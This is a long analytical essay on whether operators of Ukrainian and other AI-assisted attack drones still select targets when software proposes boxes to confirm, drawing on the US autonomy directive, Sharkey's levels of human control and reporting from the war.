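# Machine-proposed target boxes on attack drones: does the operator who confirms one still select the target?

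## How a drone proposes a target and the operator confirms it

Some attack drones carry software that searches the camera feed for vehicles and people, draws a rectangle around each one it finds, and steers the drone into the one its operator picks. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both armies fly huge numbers of small explosive drones. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Many were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small multirotor aircraft whose pilot watches live video from the nose camera and crashes the drone into a target.

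The last few hundred metres of such a flight are the hardest to fly by hand, so software now often takes over from the pilot and steers the drone into the target, which is called terminal guidance. Before it can begin, a person or machine must fix the target. How that happens varies from system to system, and news reports that call them all "AI drones" tend to obscure the difference.

### One strike, from video to impact

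The operator of a drone that proposes targets flies it to an area where the unit expects to find the enemy, and the camera sends video back by radio. The picture is often bad. CSIS found crews still relying on low-resolution analog video because it is cheap and dependable, and lists a signal delay of two to three seconds among the problems pilots face.

A detector processes the video as it arrives. It is a neural network, a program that engineers train on many labelled pictures (here of tanks, trucks, guns and soldiers) until it can mark similar shapes in new ones. The Ukrainian government keeps one such collection of pictures, with five million annotated battlefield frames, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons*. The detector draws a rectangle, called the proposed box, around each match. The objects proposed at a given moment make up the candidate set, which may hold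 a single truck or half a column.

A box marks a kind of object, which may tell the operator less than it seems to. CSIS describes a Ukrainian kit called ZIR whose software detects targets by itself and can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, said that such software can tell a tank from a person, but that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, remained an unsolved problem. So when the ministry writes that neural networks detect "enemy equipment and personnel", the judgment that a target is the enemy's must rest on something other than the software, most likely where the drone is flying and what the operator knows about the place. Detectors also miss some real targets and box some things that are not targets.

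The operator then puts the cursor on one of the boxes and clicks to accept it, which is why this arrangement is called click-to-confirm. The software is now in lock, meaning it follows that object from frame to frame and can steer the drone to it.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that once a drone is locked onto a target, it keeps flying toward it even after enemy jamming has cut its link to the operator. While the link survives, the operator may still be able to call off the strike. A reporter for WhoWhatWhy watched a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules. The operator locked onto an old Lada, a green marker on the screen turned red, and the drone dived at the car by itself. Just before impact, the operator took back control so the car could be used again. Had the link failed during the dive, the operator could not have stopped the drone.

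### Marking anything on the screen

Free designation is older and simpler than click-to-confirm. The operator marks any object or point in the picture, whether or not the software has boxed it, and the drone locks onto it. According to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot might choose a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence launcher, and the drone keeps heading for that target after the connection falters. The newspaper compares this with the focus tracking on any decent digital camera and is unimpressed by the label "AI" for it. Bondar told the newspaper that marketing drives much of the AI talk around Ukrainian drones.

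With VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, the pilot flies to the area, searches for a target, confirms it by eye and only then switches on the lock. The software takes over the descent, and the pilot can nudge the drone's course for as long as the link lasts.

The report *Ukranian Drones* describes a strike with a drone called the Bumblebee that shows how much human work can come before the lock. The target was a position in a building. One of the two crew members, Bober, checked the imagery, then a digital map, and agreed that they had found it. The other, Lipa, locked on and toggled a switch that released the drone from human control. The signal dropped during the descent, but the drone still hit the building's outer wall. The target types that CSIS lists for ZIR don't include buildings, so an operator who could only choose among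 boxes from a similar detector might have had nothing to click.

Free designation and click-to-confirm end with the same lock and dive, but they differ in whether the operator or the software finds the target. In free designation, the operator searches the video and the software tracks what the operator finds, whereas in click-to-confirm the software searches first and the operator chooses from the candidates it proposes. If a drone offers both, the operator can also choose a target the software did not propose.

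A box on the screen can mark either a target the pilot has already chosen or one the software is proposing, and the two can look alike in a still frame from a strike video. The Fourth Law showed CSIS an FPV video feed in which a pilot spotted a moving truck in a zoomed part of the picture and flipped a single switch. A red square then closed around the truck and the software took control. That square appeared after the pilot had chosen the truck, whereas a proposed box appears before any choice.

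### Why jamming led to both

Both arrangements address the radio link's tendency to fail at the end of the flight. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect the area roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so the pilot loses the connection to the drone during its final approach. Hills and buildings also cut the signal of a low-flying drone, and Ukraine's own jamming sometimes affects Ukrainian drones. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot, Mex, as saying of a 20-kilometre strike against what appeared to be a Russian tank that without the added guidance "we simply could not hit it."

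A lock solves this by letting the operator choose the target earlier, while the picture is still good and the drone is outside the jammer's reach. The drone no longer needs the link after that. Free designation is enough for this purpose.

But choosing a target earlier also means choosing it from farther away, where even a truck is hard to make out. CSIS reports that recognition software has increased the distance at which a drone can pick out a target from 300 metres to about a kilometre on average in combat. In Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda (2026), an enthusiastic speaker says that the pilot may not see the target at all, while the AI finds it from a kilometre away and puts a small square on it. Fog also makes targets harder to see. In *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them*, the journalist David Axe (2025) writes that fog can force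 an ordinary FPV pilot to fly within some 50 feet of a vehicle to see its shape, whereas Azov's newer drones can pick out vehicle shapes in poor visibility.

That Radio Svoboda remark is praise, but it also bears closely on the central issue in the dispute over the operator's click. If the software can find a target that the operator cannot see, the operator who confirms it is relying on the software to be right.

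Software that tracks a target the operator has marked can also develop into software that proposes targets. Early locks followed a patch of pixels, and a shadow or a line of trees could break them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one of the biggest changes in the company's software was its ability to recognise the target itself as it passes through shade. A network that can recognise a truck in order to keep tracking it has part of the ability needed to point out a truck nobody has marked. But the two are separate products. In the road map the company gave CSIS, terminal guidance was the first stage, and automatic targeting, two stages later, was still in testing.

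Besides countering jamming, autonomous features help Ukraine cope with a shortage of soldiers. CSIS found that crews can learn to use drones with these features in anything from half an hour to a day, whereas manual flying once took extensive practice. Software that searches for targets also spares a tired operator some of the work.

### The Azov videos

Strike videos published by the 1st Azov Corps of Ukraine's National Guard give an unusually clear public view of click-to-confirm. The corps shot them around Dobropillia, near Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, and the German newspaper Bild analysed them in December 2025. *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control*, an English summary of Bild's analysis on benborges.xyz, describes the operator's screen. Green boxes surround potential targets, and purple marks targets that are "pre-recognized". When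 the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the chosen target turns red. The software can track several objects at once, and the operator can set priorities among them.

The meaning of "pre-recognized" is less clear than the colours. Green may mark an object the software has detected, and purple one it has also matched with a known type, such as a particular class of vehicle. Or someone may have identified the purple objects beforehand, for instance from a reconnaissance flight. On the first reading, the software has already ranked the options when the operator clicks, whereas on the second, a person has already looked at the purple objects.

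A Ukrainian source who works on putting such drones into service confirmed to Bild that the footage was genuine. The source said the videos show real AI, "insofar as one can call it that", and that specialists prefer the term "advanced computer vision". Sergey Sumlenny, who directs the European Resilience Initiative Center in Berlin, told the paper that fully automatic strikes were not in use at this stage because the front was too chaotic and the drones might hit friendly equipment. This fits what Bondar said about telling one side's soldiers from the other's. One reason to keep a person in the sequence is that the person can know which side a truck belongs to.

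Because Azov chose which footage to publish, it is poor evidence of how often operators reject a box, how long they look before they click, or what happened on the unpublished flights. The videos are still good evidence of what the interface looks like.

A later Azov video, posted on 16 April 2026, shows a Hornet, a fixed-wing drone with a range of more than 100 kilometres, hitting a Russian truck. Bild reported Hornet strikes up to 65 kilometres inside Russian-held territory, according to Khomenko in the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. According to the caption in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a red square marks the drone's "potential target". In the December footage, red meant that the operator had already approved the target. The two systems may use different colours, or the caption may be imprecise. Either way, the colour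 of a square in a published clip is weak evidence of whether the software or the operator put it there.

At such distances, official descriptions sometimes leave out the operator's confirmation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) sets out the defence ministry's account of its mid-range strike drones. An operator flies the drone until it reaches a designated map square, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. They recognise military equipment, assign a tracking marker automatically, lock on and dive. The account includes no step in which a person accepts the marker. Elsewhere, the ministry maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement, and Euromaidan Press reports that Tsvok, the head of the ministry's Defense AI Center, has also said that a human makes the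 final decision. The two accounts are compatible if the operator approves the marker over a surviving link, or if sending the drone to that square counts as the decision, but these would be very different kinds of control.

In one reported case, by contrast, no human chose the targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed it. According to the journal, drones flying without a constant live link had become fairly common in Ukraine, but this test was new because nobody approved the targets.

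### TFL-1 and its three modes

The Fourth Law's TFL-1 is probably the best-documented module of this family, and it shows how little the word "AI" reveals about who chooses. It is a small add-on for FPV drones that costs between 50 and 100 dollars. According to Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, a piece for RBC-Ukraine that draws on the French newspaper Le Monde, it steers the last 400 to 500 metres of the flight, and around 20 brigades use it. It has three modes, each with its own colour:

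- green, for manual tracking
- red, for AI targeting
- blue, for an enhanced neural-network mode against armoured vehicles

The published descriptions do not show the machine choosing targets in red and blue, though the labels could suggest that it does and that the pilot chooses in green. Velhan never describes the module as proposing targets, and in the demonstration to CSIS the pilot found the truck. DroneXL (2026) describes the company's current "Level 1" autonomy similarly: an operator designates a target from up to 1,000 metres away, and the drone locks on and completes the strike.

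TFL-1 is probably a free-designation system with progressively better tracking, and its modes probably differ in how the software follows a target. Some statements suggest that it also proposes targets. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reports that, according to the company, its system can determine the type of a target, whether moving or still, and fly to its centre. In UNITED24 Media, Oleksii Babenko, who runs the drone maker Vyriy, praised the module as "artificial intelligence for target detection". But software can identify the type of vehicle a pilot has marked without having suggested it. The public descriptions don't make clear whether the blue mode also boxes armour that no pilot has pointed to.

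### How common these systems are

In 2024 the Ukrainian military began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of that year's production, based on CSIS figures. Two years later, Fourth Law alone supplies modules for tens of thousands of Ukrainian-made drones every month, according to reporting that DroneXL cites.

By September 2026, Ukrainian units were using more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones, and Brave1 Market, the government's online marketplace for defence technology, offers 46 AI products. The ministry wants every drone on the front line to have computer vision and AI.

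The 46 products include systems for target recognition, terminal guidance and optical stabilisation, and stabilisation plays no part in choosing a target. The ministry gives no breakdown, so these figures do not show how many of the products draw boxes for an operator to accept. The limited evidence available suggests that holding a lock is still more common than proposing targets. The French research institute Ifri finds that most front-line uses of AI in this war are narrow, such as terminal guidance, route correction and target tracking.

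The same caution applies to the ministry's newest figures. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that successful strikes with AI guidance had grown tenfold since the start of 2026, but doesn't give the starting number. It also describes a test in which seven companies' drones each had to fly two kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting it in at least two of three attempts. The release focuses on guidance and does not make clear whether the pilot or the software detected the vehicle. Public descriptions of these systems typically give much more detail about whether the drone reaches its target than about how the target was chosen.

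Russia fields similar equipment. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on targets its operators have determined, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. An expert quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* likewise says that Russian operators still have to determine the target and that the drones are getting better at pursuing it.

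### Who selected the target?

When an operator finds a truck and marks it, few people would doubt that the operator selected it. It is harder to say who selected the target on the Azov screen, where the software searched the picture and put boxes around some things and not others, and the operator accepted one of the boxes, perhaps from a kilometre away on a poor image. Governments attach legal and moral weight to the answer, and the main distinction in the US directive on autonomy in weapons is whether an operator selected the target.

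One answer is that the operator selected the target, because a proposal harms nobody and the drone attacks only what a person has chosen. Another is that the machine did much of the selecting when it determined which objects would appear as candidates, so the operator's click mostly approves its choice. A third is that the click alone doesn't settle who selected the target. On this view, the answer depends on conditions an outsider could check, such as whether the system responds to the reasons that ought to govern an attack and whether someone who understood the system can answer for the result.

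## The view that the operator still selects the target

Suppose the software on an Azov drone boxes six trucks on a road near Dobropillia. The operator clicks the fourth, the drone hits it, and the other five drive on. The detector marked all six in the same way, so the operator's click, not the detection, explains why the drone hit the fourth truck and not the others. If the operator had not clicked any box, the drone would not have hit anything.

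The main argument that the operator still selects the target is that finding something does not amount to choosing to attack it. Its defenders can accept that the software did the searching, and even that it searched better than a tired person with a grainy picture could.

The US military has held a version of this view since 2012 and states it most fully in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The directive is internal policy that binds only American forces, so Ukrainian drone units need not follow it. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks have produced no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and people outside the Pentagon have borrowed the directive's terms. Those terms came up in the February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, according to Just Security's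 *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

### What the software may do

The glossary of the 2023 directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

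Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to operators, prioritise selected targets, time the shot, and provide terminal guidance. It may do these things only if the operator keeps control over "the decision to select" the targets.

The list matches the strike sequence of a click-to-confirm drone almost step for step. The detector acquires and identifies potential targets as it searches the video. The proposed boxes are cues, the lock is tracking, and the dive is terminal guidance. So under the American definitions, a drone can do all of this and remain semi-autonomous, as long as a person chooses which box it flies into. The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), already listed target cueing, so the Pentagon did not add it to accommodate recent drones.

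One item on the list fits less well. The software may prioritise *selected* targets, meaning that it can rank them after the operator has chosen them. Software that ranks the boxes before the operator has chosen any (one possible meaning of the purple "pre-recognized" marks in the Azov videos) is prioritising potential targets instead. The list is open-ended, so this doesn't take such a drone out of the semi-autonomous category, but this is where the software's work comes closest to the operator's.

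The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. A crew fires such a missile toward an area, its seeker switches on in flight, and it homes in on what it finds there. Nobody confirms the target at that stage. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it as likely as possible that the only targets within the seeker's reach are ones an operator has already selected. If that counts as human selection, an operator who looks at one particular truck on a screen and accepts the box around it has a stronger claim to have selected the target. A critic could instead conclude that the Pentagon drew the category too wide.

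The definition also includes the word "intended," so whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on how the military means to use it, even if the weapon is physically able to do more.

### Why a kind of target is not enough

An operator may select a group as well as a single object, so it matters how wide a group can be. The 2023 glossary limits a "specific target group" to one distinct set of potential targets, for example a certain tank formation, flotilla or flight of enemy planes. It excludes general classes of target and specific types, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft".

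Without this exclusion, hardly any weapon would count as autonomous. If a tank model counted as a group, an officer could enter the name of the model, send a drone across the front, and claim to have selected every such tank the drone hit, including tanks nobody knew were there. Somebody always decides what kinds of thing a weapon should attack, so any autonomous weapon that could tell a tank from a truck would qualify as semi-autonomous.

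A detector marks objects by class, such as truck or tank, and by the directive's standard a class is never a selected target. On this view, the software proposes individual objects only as members of a class, and the operator singles one out for attack by clicking on it.

The 2012 directive used the phrase "specific target groups" without defining it in the glossary, and the explicit ban on counting general classes of targets as groups came in 2023. Just Security still finds the term too loose. It questions whether something as broad as "any armored vehicle" could count as a group, though the glossary's exclusion of general classes seems to rule that out. The harder problem is that a group can disperse between selection and attack. In Just Security's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered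 to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. Just Security thinks that letting the drones hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice. The glossary does not address this case.

A click-to-confirm drone largely avoids this difficulty, because its operator makes the choice once the drone has arrived and the tanks are on the screen, wherever they have gone. The click is a later and more specific choice than a commander's approval of a strike 20 minutes earlier from an older photograph. This seems to be a real advantage, though it is easy to miss when comparing the click only with a pilot flying by hand.

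It is less clear that some of Ukraine's longer-range drones pass the same test. The defence ministry says operators fly them to a map square, where onboard software takes over the targeting. A map square is not a group of targets. If no person accepts the marker that the software puts on a vehicle there, the operator has chosen only a place and a class of target (military equipment), and the machine has selected the target under the American glossary. If a person does accept the marker over a link that still works, the drone is semi-autonomous. The published account leaves out whether a person accepts the marker, so it is not enough to classify these drones.

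### "Identification" and "determination"

The glossary awkwardly uses the same word for what the software may do and what the operator must do. It allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets, but it defines target selection, which the operator must keep, as the "identification" of a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement".

In 2012 the Pentagon defined target selection as "the determination that" a target or group "is to be engaged". This wording supports the view that the operator still selects the target better than "identification" does. A determination is a decision, and software that has boxed a truck has at most determined that the object looks like a truck, not that it is to be engaged. "Identification" is a weaker word, and engineers routinely use it for what detectors do.

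The directive does not explain the change. The Department of Defense wrote in its public account of the 2023 update that the changes reflected advances in technology, which is too general to explain this one. The drafters may have seen no difference between the two wordings. Both versions keep the condition about control over the decision to select, so selecting is a decision in both. The 2023 version also dropped the word "human" before "operator" in these definitions, which changes little because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

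Still, the new wording makes the answer depend on the words "for engagement". A person or a machine has to turn an identification into an identification for engagement, and the directive's definition doesn't reserve that role for people. The directive's opening pages extend its scope to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", so the Pentagon itself treats target selection as something a machine can do. Whether a machine selected the target in a given strike depends on the facts of that strike.

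One fairly good way to defend the view that the operator still selects the target is to look at what happens if the operator does nothing. If nobody clicks the box on a click-to-confirm drone, the drone flies on, so the software has only identified a potential target. On some other weapons, the software picks a target and attacks unless the operator stops it, so its identification was already an identification for engagement. The directive makes the same distinction. It calls a weapon that attacks by itself while a person watches with the power to stop it an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", and counts it as an autonomous weapon however attentive that person is.

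On this test, the operator selects the target even in a case that looks bad for the operator. Suppose the screen shows one box over a poor picture, and the operator clicks after half a second, having hardly looked. Nothing would have happened without the click, so on this view the operator selected the target, though carelessly. A careless choice is still the operator's, and people choose wrongly without software as well. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay by a former Army Ranger, makes a case for human judgment, but its title is a reminder of how badly that judgment can go. A soldier's mistake doesn't mean that someone else picked the target.

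Under this test, the operator's click counts for less once the link is lost. Suppose a drone loses sight of its truck behind a line of trees and the software then finds a truck on the other side. If it is the same truck, the drone is still carrying out the operator's choice, but if it is a different one, the software has selected the target. A 2012 Pentagon rule required designers to build semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, with communications degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The policy section of the 2023 directive has no such sentence. A drone meant to pick a new target after losing its link would still meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, so the policy still covers the case, but readers now have to infer from a definition what used to be an explicit design requirement. The omission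 is strange for drones that have a lock precisely because jammers will cut the link.

### What the label decides

The distinction matters to the Pentagon because it determines which weapons need extra review by senior officials under the directive. The directive doesn't ban any weapons, though Lawfare describes a widespread belief, inside and outside the department, that it does.

Senior Pentagon officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it reaches troops, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Among other things, they check that the way the weapon selects and engages targets takes account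 of risks to non-targets, and that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That last phrase is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

Semi-autonomous weapons skip this review unless they also have an autonomous mode. Suppose two drones have the same airframe, camera and detector. On one, the operator always has to click before an attack. The other also has a setting for attacking without a click, which its unit intends to use. Only the second has to go before the senior officials, even if different software would let the first attack without a click too. Some defensive systems are also exempt, such as supervised weapons that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a base or a ship.

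Semi-autonomous weapons that skip the senior review still need rigorous testing, a legal review, trained operators and an interface that those operators can readily understand. Under the directive, officials should also document the finding that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. There should therefore be a written Pentagon record that the operator will select the targets.

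The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause made an exception for the legal review, which could not be waived. The 2023 clause dropped that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires a legal review whenever the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

It is hard to establish how often the senior review has taken place. When the new version came out, Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was unclear whether any weapon had been through the review. The Pentagon had said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that later in 2023 the department would not discuss which weapons it had reviewed. Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control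 Association in Washington, told Breaking Defense that the clearer procedure gave a green light to commanders and project managers, because they would now know which criteria they had to satisfy.

Even so, contractors have good reason to prefer a weapon that needs no review over one that needs two. Just Security says defence companies often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Contractors therefore stand to gain money and time by claiming that the operator selects the target. The claim may still be true, and for a click-to-confirm drone it is true on the directive's terms. But it deserves less weight when it comes from a sales brochure than when it comes from someone who has watched the operators.

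### The Army's answer in 2019

The US Army relied on this reasoning publicly in 2019. It had invited companies to discuss ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, which would help ground combat vehicle crews find and hit targets. In the invitation, the Army wrote that it wanted to acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews did by hand. Some journalists read this as a plan for tanks that would kill by themselves.

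The Army responded by amending the invitation to state that the programme fell under Directive 3000.09 and that nothing in the notice changed Pentagon policy on autonomy. Army engineers also told reporters that the software would point out targets to the crew and that a soldier would still have to press the switch that fires the gun.

This was a good answer under the definitions. The list of permitted functions includes finding a vehicle, showing it to the gunner, helping to aim and even timing the shot. If the gunner still decides whether to attack that particular vehicle, ATLAS is semi-autonomous.

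Citing the directive was weaker as reassurance. It established which rule applied to ATLAS, but it could not establish what a gunner would do when a machine proposed targets several times faster than before, and that speed was a large part of what had worried people.

### The human spotter

Armies have long had one person find targets and another decide whether to strike them. A forward observer sees vehicles through binoculars, works out their position, and radios it to an officer, who approves or rejects the strike. The observer has narrowed the options, sometimes to one, and the officer may never see the vehicles. Most people would still say that the officer made the decision, and would not call the approval a formality just because someone else found the vehicles.

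Those who hold that the operator still selects the target compare the detector to a human spotter. The operator is in one way better placed than an officer who receives a spotter's report by radio, because the operator can see the object in the box on the same video the detector uses. If a person can nominate targets without selecting them, it is hard to see why a program that nominates targets must be selecting them.

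The obvious objection is that an officer who doubts a spotter's report can ask how the spotter knows the trucks are military, whether there are civilians nearby, and how good the view is. The spotter may also give a warning unasked, such as that there is a bus behind the trucks. Spotters know that the army can punish them for lying or recklessness. The officer has probably worked with the spotter before and has some sense of when to trust them. A proposed box has a position and perhaps a label, and the operator can't question it.

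Part of the reply is that officers can't question a radar or a thermal sight either, yet they approve strikes based on both. They trust these instruments because engineers have tested them, and a detector can be tested on many thousands of pictures whose contents are already known, which is far more testing than any human observer gets. That is true, but the operator learns from test results only how often the boxes are correct in conditions like those of the test, whereas an observer can answer questions about the particular trucks the officer is considering that morning.

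The reply about blame is more convincing. If nobody can blame the box, responsibility falls on the operator who clicked, the commander who sent the drone and the officials who put the detector into service. An officer can sometimes shift part of the fault onto a human spotter, but can't, or ought not to be able to, shift it onto software. This is consistent with the directive, which requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

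Even this argument shows only that the operator must answer for the strike, which falls slightly short of showing that the operator selected the target. A commander also answers for things that subordinates chose. People usually answer for choices they made themselves, but an operator who clicks to confirm may be answering for a choice they did not make.

### Ukraine's position

Ukraine's official position is close to the American one. The defence ministry maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement, and the head of its Defense AI Center has said much the same. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 quadcopter strikes on airfields deep inside Russia, the drones could identify and prioritise targets with onboard software and adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, but Just Security reports that operators still selected the final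 targets by hand on their screens.

"Final decision" differs slightly from the directive's "decision to select". A final decision comes after other decisions, and the software may have made some of them. The phrase would cover both an operator who looks over a whole column and picks out the command vehicle and one who answers yes or no to a single box. Under the directive, both operators have also selected the target, so the two positions lead to much the same conclusion.

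Official descriptions of this kind also concern how a weapon is supposed to work. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator carries out the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone from beginning to end. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and drone, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. STM disputes this. Similarly, in Ukraine, an unconfirmed report describes ten drones that found and killed soldiers by themselves near Chasiv Yar. If it is accurate, the attack was an exception to the ministry's policy, and it has no bearing on strikes that an operator confirmed.

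### A directive under revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 glossary is still the one to use.

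The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what a new version would contain. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and be consistent with the president's wider policy of adopting AI faster and keeping it reliable and controllable. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. It defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and intervene to correct problems. An operator who watches a drone choose its own target and can stop it has control in that sense, but the current directive classifies a weapon supervised in this way as autonomous. The definition covers all military AI, so it is weak evidence of what a revision would say about drones. But a revision that used it in place of the operator's decision to select would remove the need for the operator to confirm the target.

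A change to the sentence that bars counting classes as groups would probably matter too. If a revised glossary let an officer select "armoured vehicles in this square", a drone could search the square and attack such vehicles with no further human input and still count as semi-autonomous.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing, or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Just Security proposes a narrower change, in which the Pentagon keeps its categories and specifies how tightly bound a target group has to be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-driven chain from finding a target to striking it as itself a weapon system.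 The Pentagon would then have to classify the software that finds and proposes targets, as well as the drone that carries the explosive.

Congress may put some of this into law. A Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules take effect only if the Senate and the House of Representatives agree on the same text and the president signs it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the rules, argued that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

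The bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It also calls for human judgment, but NOTUS found no detail in the bill about what that would involve. An operator who studies a box for ten seconds and one who clicks as soon as it appears could both claim to have exercised that judgment.

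## The view that the machine has already done much of the selecting

Critics argue that the software does much of the selecting before the operator clicks. Near Dobropillia, it searched an image of a kilometre of road, with its wrecks, sheds, trees and passing cars, and drew six target boxes. The operator then chose one of the six, the fourth truck. On this view, the software narrowed the choice much more than the operator did.

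Critics can grant that the operator's click makes a difference. They argue that a person who picks from a short list has selected less than one who searched the road, and that a person who confirms a single proposal has selected less still. At some point on that scale, "the operator selected the target" stops being a fair description, but it is hard to say where.

### Sharkey's ladder

The usual scale of human control comes from Noel Sharkey's *Staying in the loop* (2016). Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on robotic weapons. Sharkey adapted the scale from research on how people supervise machinery. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), also by Sharkey, explains the scale for diplomats and gives a judgment on each level.

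| What the software does | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plays no part in choosing the target | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| Provides a list of targets | Chooses which to attack | Acceptable only if the person really deliberates |
| Selects one target | Must approve it before the attack | Unacceptable |
| Selects a target and will attack it | Has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
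| Selects a target and attacks it | Nothing | Unacceptable |

The verdicts rest largely on psychology. When people reason quickly and automatically rather than slowly and deliberately, they jump to conclusions, fail to consider what evidence is missing and tend to accept whatever someone suggests. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks like an enemy until the observer glances around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. A machine that offers a target gives fast reasoning a ready answer, and the resulting tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking is called automation bias. Sharkey therefore distrusts ranked lists, because a hurried person will take the top item, and considers asking for approval of a single target worse, citing an experiment in which missile operators became less accurate when the computer's advice was wrong.

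The American directive puts choosing from a list and approving a single target in the same semi-autonomous category, because in both cases there is no attack until an operator acts. Sharkey puts them in separate categories. The Pentagon and Sharkey would therefore agree about a weapon that attacks unless someone stops it, but they disagree about a drone that proposes one target and waits for approval.

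Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) used the ladder less categorically. They adopted its five levels, slightly reworded, for a set of if-then rules. The "if" part would describe conditions such as where the weapon will operate and how it performs its tasks, and the "then" part would state the level of human control that the law requires for that use. Under such rules, approving a single box might be enough over an empty minefield but far too little in a village.

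### Many boxes, one box, a countdown

The operator of the Azov screen with several green boxes is choosing from a list. If the purple "pre-recognized" marks mean that the software has put some candidates ahead of others, the screen is closer to the ranked list that worried Sharkey.

War on the Rocks relays the writer Paul Scharre's account of a design with one recommended target, in which one person supervises a group of uncrewed aircraft. On a search-and-destroy mission the aircraft find targets themselves and "cue up their recommended classification to the human for confirmation". Once the person has confirmed the classification, the system prompts the person again for permission to fire. The person therefore decides whether the object is a tank separately from whether to attack it. A single click on a proposed box decides both at once, and an operator who has thought only about the classification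 may not notice having also decided to attack.

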